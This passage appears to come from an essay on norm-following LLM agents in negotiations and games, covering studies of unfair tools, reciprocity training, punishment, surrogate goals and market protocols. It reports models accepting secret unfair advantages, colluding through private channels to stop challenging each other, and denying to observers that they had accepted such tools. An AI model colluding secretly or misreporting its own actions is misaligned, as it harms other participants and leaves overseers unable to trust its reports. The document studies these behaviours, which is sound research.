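Instructions to maximise points explain part of this. Without them, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models answered as before. A warning about the ethics of using the tool had a larger effect, reducing acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger open-weight models and the four models that Zeng and Rudzicz ran through online services. Three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time. Most of the models could evidently recognise a norm against using the tool, but applied it only when warned.

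Refusals also depended on the offer's wording. When the offer described the same private tool without calling it unfair, both models that had refused often accepted. Zeng and Rudzicz found a similar pattern in four newer models. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
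|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat every acceptance as a failure. An agent could reasonably think that using a tool offered during a competitive game is legitimate if nobody says otherwise. But even the neutral offer made clear that access was private and exclusive, so an agent that cared about the other players had enough information to object.

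For exploitation, the effect of wording matters more than the exact percentages. An agent has to decide what kind of situation it is in before it can judge what is appropriate. Someone who wants it to break a norm can describe the situation so that the norm doesn't seem to apply, much as the learner in Trust-and-Split misdescribed which hand had won. Someone offering a real agent a secret advantage, for example, doesn't have to call it unfair.

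The tools harmed the other players. In one of the games, Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Zeng and Rudzicz observed play only among four small open-weight models. Once two of them shared a private channel, they challenged at 31% of their opportunities, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. In about three-quarters of their secret messages, they promised not to challenge each other. The remaining players did not know about the channel, so a norm of punishing cheats could not help them.

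Asking agents whether they had accepted a tool was not a reliable way to find out. When an observer could see only the agent's own report, the two GPT models sometimes denied having accepted, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were open to everyone, so it may not have been trying to hide something it considered wrong.

A single refusal could still prevent an alliance. When the hint was described as unfair, GPT-4.1 always accepted it, but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so GPT-4.1 formed an alliance only 3% of the time.

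## Protections against exploitation

Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals protected the other players from GPT-4.1, but a principal can't count on strangers to show similar restraint. The principal can teach its own agent to respond to bad treatment, rely on other traders to punish cheats, prepare the agent for threats, or send it only to markets that enforce their rules. Some of these defences rely on rewards or payoffs, so they may turn the norm-following agent they protect into a maximiser.

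### Answering in kind

An agent can play tit-for-tat by copying the other player's last move, without comparing outcomes. But the strategy handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting, and with the payoffs that Piche and colleagues use, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If both players overlook one defection in four, the alternation lasts about four rounds on average. This leniency is fairly safe, because someone who always defects against such a player gets 5 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 2, and would still do better by cooperating.

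In a negotiation, it is less clear what copying the other side would mean. Piche and colleagues found that a model prompted to reciprocate behaved much like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split or in a similar game without messages. They got better results from training with Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

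In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of a move is how much better the agent does after making it than it does on average from the same position. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. This is the kind of training that led Piche and colleagues' other agents to defect. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round *t*, *A*¹ₜ, with

*A*¹ₜ + *βγ* *A*²ₜ *S*ₜ.

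Here *A*²ₜ is the other agent's advantage, *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ* is a discount factor. *S*ₜ adds up agent 1's own advantages in all earlier rounds *k*, giving more weight to recent ones:

*S*ₜ = Σ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*¹ₖ.

Suppose *βγ* is 0.5, and that leaving some coins to its partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner. If the agent has done well so far and *S* is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes the generous move more likely. If *S* is −2, the total is −4 and training makes the move less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when it has done well so far.

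Duque and colleagues derived the rule by assuming that the other agent favours actions it expects to bring high rewards. Such an agent has a reason to treat its partner well if its own later rewards depend on doing so.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "reciprocator" is the agent trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Agent | Earns against its own kind | Earns against a claimer | Claimer earns against it |
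|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Claimer | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A claimer earns much less from reciprocators than reciprocators earn from each other. This is why the learner that Piche and colleagues trained against a fixed reciprocator ended up cooperating. The drawback of this protection is that two reciprocators each earn about 8 points less than two sharers do.

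The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which a firm can calculate for copies of its own agent but not for a rival's. The finished agent doesn't need this information.

It is debatable whether the trained agent follows a norm. Rewards shaped it, but it receives none when it plays. It reads the history of the game and responds, much as a Hadza bow maker can use a design improved by generations of trial and error. But it also took some advantage of agents that always share, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. A norm of reciprocity gives no reason to treat a generous partner that way, so the agent seems to have also learned something about which actions earn more points. Researchers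 could investigate further by changing the payoffs so that reciprocating no longer earns more points, and checking whether the agent still reciprocates.

### Who pays for punishment

Reciprocity is harder to direct at the right agent in a larger group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to any number of agents by adding one term for each of the others. Every term contains the same *S*, which measures how well the agent has done but not who was responsible, so when the agent has done badly, the rule pushes it to treat everyone worse.

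People who stop contributing to a joint project because of one free rider have a similar problem, since they lose the project's benefits too. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* contrasts this with punishing the free rider directly, which lets the others keep cooperating.

Punishment can protect honest traders, but it can also sustain exploitation. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that it can stabilise almost any conduct. Suppose breaking a rule saves a trader 5, but ten other traders each impose a loss of 2 on anyone who breaks it. A trader who breaks the rule then loses 15 overall, whether the rule requires sellers to mention rust or forbids light agents from asking dark ones for an equal share. A norm-following agent that punishes rule-breakers may therefore be helping to enforce its own exploitation.

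Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off. Traders who keep the rule but never punish anyone, whom economists call *second-order free riders*, get the same protection without that loss. If others copy them because they do better, punishment dies out. In models like Boyd and Richerson's, group members also punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish *them*, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, find this unrealistic. They also reject two other common solutions. Some researchers assume that punishers suffer no loss, while others leave punishment to the state, although people cooperated before there were states.

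Their own explanation depends on how people learn. In their model, people tend to copy whoever does best, but they also have some tendency to copy the majority. Let *α* be the weight on copying the majority and 1 − *α* the weight on copying success. Without punishment, *α* has to be more than a half to sustain costly cooperation, which Henrich and Boyd consider implausible because no useful new practice could then spread. Sustaining punishment takes much less. If people fail to do what they intend with probability *e*, punishing costs *φ*, and each punishment costs its target *ρ*, then *α* only has to exceed about

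*eφ*/*ρ*.

If traders slip once in fifty times, and each spends 1 to impose a loss of 2, the threshold weight on copying the majority is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%. The threshold is low because people rarely break the rule when most others punish, so punishers spend little more than free riders do. If the tendency to copy the majority is weaker than this, the group can also punish people who fail to punish. Failures to punish are rarer still, because they require one person to break the rule and another to let it pass. With enough levels of punishment, even a very weak tendency to copy the majority is sufficient.

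Punishing exploiters doesn't require agents with a fixed objective. It works better when agents copy common practice without checking whether they benefit, because maximisers would leave the punishing to others. But copying the majority only preserves punishment that is already common. In a new market where few traders punish exploiters, it leads agents not to punish them.

The price of punishing also affects how much people contribute to the group. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten people could pay to punish each other, and new participants gradually replaced old ones. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent. At 2 cents they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations, and at 5 cents they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations.

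Groups can reduce the burden of punishing cheaters by acting together. Scientific American's *punishing cheaters* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which each punisher loses less as more others join in. A software agent may lose almost nothing by refusing to deal with a known cheat if other partners are available.

A group can also pay others to punish, as societies do with police and courts. But *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) points out that people can free ride on these too, by not contributing to their upkeep. In the paper's model, a fund that rewards cooperators helps such a system get started, especially if it also rewards people who pay for the punishment. An online market can more simply fund punishment by taking a fee from every sale.

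### Norms that resist invasion

A group needs less punishment if its members would lose by breaking its norms. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) presents software that finds such norms by monitoring how agents interact. The paper calls a norm *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone follows it, a newcomer with a different norm does worse.

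They tested the software on simulated cars at a junction. A car scores 1 if it drives on safely, 0.7 if it stops and avoids a collision, and 0 if it crashes. Suppose two cars are on crossing paths, and everyone gives way to the car on the right. A newcomer is on each side half the time, so its average score depends on its own norm as follows.

| Newcomer's norm | Score on the left | Score on the right | Average |
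|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

When the other drivers give way to the right, an aggressive driver that never gives way can't take advantage of them, because it crashes whenever it is on the left. Giving way to the left is just as stable once everyone does it. In 1,000 simulations, cars adopted giving way to the left in 51% of games of this kind and giving way to the right in the other 49%.

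The software starts by giving each possible norm to an equal share of the cars. It then lets norms spread according to their success. If a share *F* of the cars follows a norm with an average score of *f*, and the average for all norms is *m*, the share in the next round is

*F* + *F*(*f* − *m*).

For example, suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. When scores are added up as Morales and colleagues do, the first group scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.6. The average is 0.425, so 59% of the cars give way to the right in the next round.

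Morales and colleagues tested whether the resulting set of norms would last by running 100 simulations in which cars following randomly chosen alternative norms kept arriving. The original set prevailed in every simulation, although a burst of newcomers sometimes displaced it for a few rounds.

The decent seller's norm would fail this test, because if one buyer opened at 10, others would soon do the same. A designer who ran the test beforehand would know that the norm can be exploited and needs a limit, a punishment or a different rule for setting the price.

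Each car obeys its current prohibitions without maximising anything. The maximising happens when norms spread, so the result depends on how success is scored. When Morales and colleagues gave cars the same score for stopping as for crashing, the population settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When stopping scored as much as driving on, every car gave way and none moved. The model has no sanctions, so it can't sustain a norm that serves the group but goes against its members' individual interests.

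The test also does not cover newcomers that recognise each other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a "secret handshake" that lets newcomers invade a population that follows a wasteful strategy. They behave like everyone else towards the existing members but cooperate among themselves. For example, a norm of haggling for hours might survive any single impatient trader, but not a group of traders who identify each other by a code word and split the difference at once.

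### Redirecting threats

A norm of refusing all threats can still lead to a bad outcome. If the buyer who wanted 10 off the price posts the false review after the seller refuses, the seller loses 12 and nobody gains.

With a *surrogate goal*, the seller's agent gives in to threats as often as before, but the threats it refuses do less damage. The owner tells the agent to treat a buyer's threat to burn 1 unit of the buyer's own money exactly as it would treat a threat to write a false review, so both threats are equally likely to succeed. Burning the money costs the buyer as much as writing the review but does not harm the seller.

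| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | −10 | +10 |
| The agent refuses, and the buyer posts the review | −12 | −1 |
| The agent refuses, and the buyer burns the money | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the agent gives in half the time, and the buyer always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. Replacing the review with the money cuts the seller's average loss from 11 to 5 and leaves the buyer's average gain at 4.5. Because the buyer is no worse off, it has no reason to resist the change. The owner also doesn't need to work out how likely threats are, or how much it would take to buy the buyer off.

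The arrangement works only if the buyer believes the agent will respond to a threat to burn money the same way it responds to a threat about a review. Otherwise the buyer will keep using the review threat. Even if the buyer believes this, they have no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. The owner could encourage the switch by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to review threats, but this could backfire with a buyer who has never heard of surrogate goals.

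*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested whether language models can behave this way. Its 101 scenarios, written with the help of GPT-4, each pair an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in to each threat.

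The simplest method was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. Another was to train GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the ordinary ones. A third method used three separate prompts:

1. One prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, another asks the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. A final prompt asks the model to respond to the rewritten scenario.

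The final prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals or burning money. This matters because a model told that the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in, and the buyer would then have no reason to make that threat.

Training made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method worked well with stronger models, but GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced a usable result.

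An agent with a surrogate goal should not start caring about burning money in general. The team tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, and training changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't.

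A norm-following agent can adopt a surrogate goal without having anything to maximise, because the three-step method is a rule about which situations to treat alike. The agent can apply it by asking what would be appropriate if the threat were the ordinary one. Its norms for responding to threats stay the same.

The experiments tested only the target's side. No agent chose which threat to make, so the experiments don't show whether a real opponent would believe the target and switch to threatening to burn money. The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are much less capable than those of late 2026. They could only give in or refuse, and it would be harder to decide what counts as the same response if the target could, for example, run advertisements to counter the rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract with each kind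 of threat.

### Rules of the venue

A market can spare its traders much of this preparation by setting rules for how they make offers, as electronic institutions do. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding such rules to the Agent2Agent protocol. Software between the agents checks each message before passing it on. It returns messages that break a fixed rule and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous offer.

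When agents haggle, every offer must state its turn number, the proposed division and the deadline. The software checks that the shares don't add up to more than the whole and that nobody has changed the deadline. An agent may not make its own terms worse twice in a row without giving a reason. This rule could protect an accommodating agent from conceding by accident.

Auctions can offer stronger protection. In the proposed auction, each agent seals its bid by sending a *commitment*, a code computed from the bid and a random number. Nobody can work out the bid from the code. The bidder later reveals both numbers, and the software recomputes the code, which will not match if the bid has changed. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

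Suppose three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid those amounts. The third agent wins, pays the second-highest bid of 65, and gains 25. It would still pay 65 if it bid 80, and would lose the item if it bid 60. No bid does better than its true value, so an honest agent needs no strategy and no estimate of its rivals. It doesn't need a utility function either, because its principal can tell it the most it should pay.

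Albayaydh and Zhao tested the haggling rules on two small models from Meta. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Their joint value reached its maximum of 400 if each agent took all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods equally gave 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations, and the last two columns leave out those that ended without a deal.

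| Model | Rules | Deals | Average joint value, share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

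The format made agreement more reliable, though by less than it appears. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 had apparently failed to agree, and found that two contained clear agreements their software had missed. The checks made results more consistent but hardly changed the average. Many deals were still not much better than an equal split, since agents can't learn which trade to look for from a rule about the form of offers.

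In 30 auctions per model, the agent with the highest value always won. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was always its true value of 90, while Llama 3.1 bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule that rewards honest bidding doesn't guarantee that a model will bid honestly. The auction did protect Llama 3.1 from its inaccurate bids, because if its rivals bid their true values, it paid 65 whether it bid 75 or 100. But an agent that bids 100 for something worth 90 would still overpay if a rival bid 95.

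In a third test, three agents had to agree on how to share five tasks, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. The test provides little evidence about the value of rules because, by mistake, the agents would have received the same strict instructions in every condition.

None of these tests included an agent trained to exploit the other side, and both sides always ran on the same model. The checks would catch a late bid or an altered deadline, but they cannot detect manipulation in a message that follows the required format. They would accept an opening offer of 20 for the bicycle, and also a claim that scissors beat rock unless someone writes a rule against it. Switching to an auction would remove the incentive for a low opening offer, but only if buyers compete. With two buyers who value the bicycle at 80 and 65, the seller gets 65, but with only one buyer, the seller gets its minimum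 price of 40.

### Strangers and regular partners

An agent can defend itself through reciprocity and surrogate goals, while sanctions and venue rules protect it from outside. How useful each protection is depends on whether the parties will meet again.

| Defence | One sale to a stranger | Repeated dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | There is no later round in which to respond. | It works if the agent notices the breach and remembers it. |
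| Surrogate goal | The stranger must know about it and believe it. | The other side can learn how the agent responds. |
| Group sanctions | News of a breach must reach the stranger's future partners. | The victim can also respond itself. |
| Enforced protocol | It works from the first message. | It still works, but regular partners may need it less. |

Outside defences are generally better for a single sale to a stranger, because the stranger can read a market's rules before making an offer but can't see the other agent's dispositions. Enforcement can also protect against an unscrupulous partner, as it did when GPT-4.1 had a binding contract with the Qwen model that kept breaking its promises.

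An agent's own conduct protects it more when it deals with regular partners. An agent that reciprocates can punish vague promises or misleading messages that no protocol forbids, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act. Its principal can also adopt this defence without anyone else's agreement, whereas traders in a market have to agree on its rules and may disagree about which ones are fair.

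Even in a well-run market, a norm-following agent needs its own defence against false descriptions of the situation. The agent in Trust-and-Split should check the claim that scissors beat rock against the rules of the game before accepting it. This is a norm about when to believe the other side, and following it doesn't require the agent to maximise its points.
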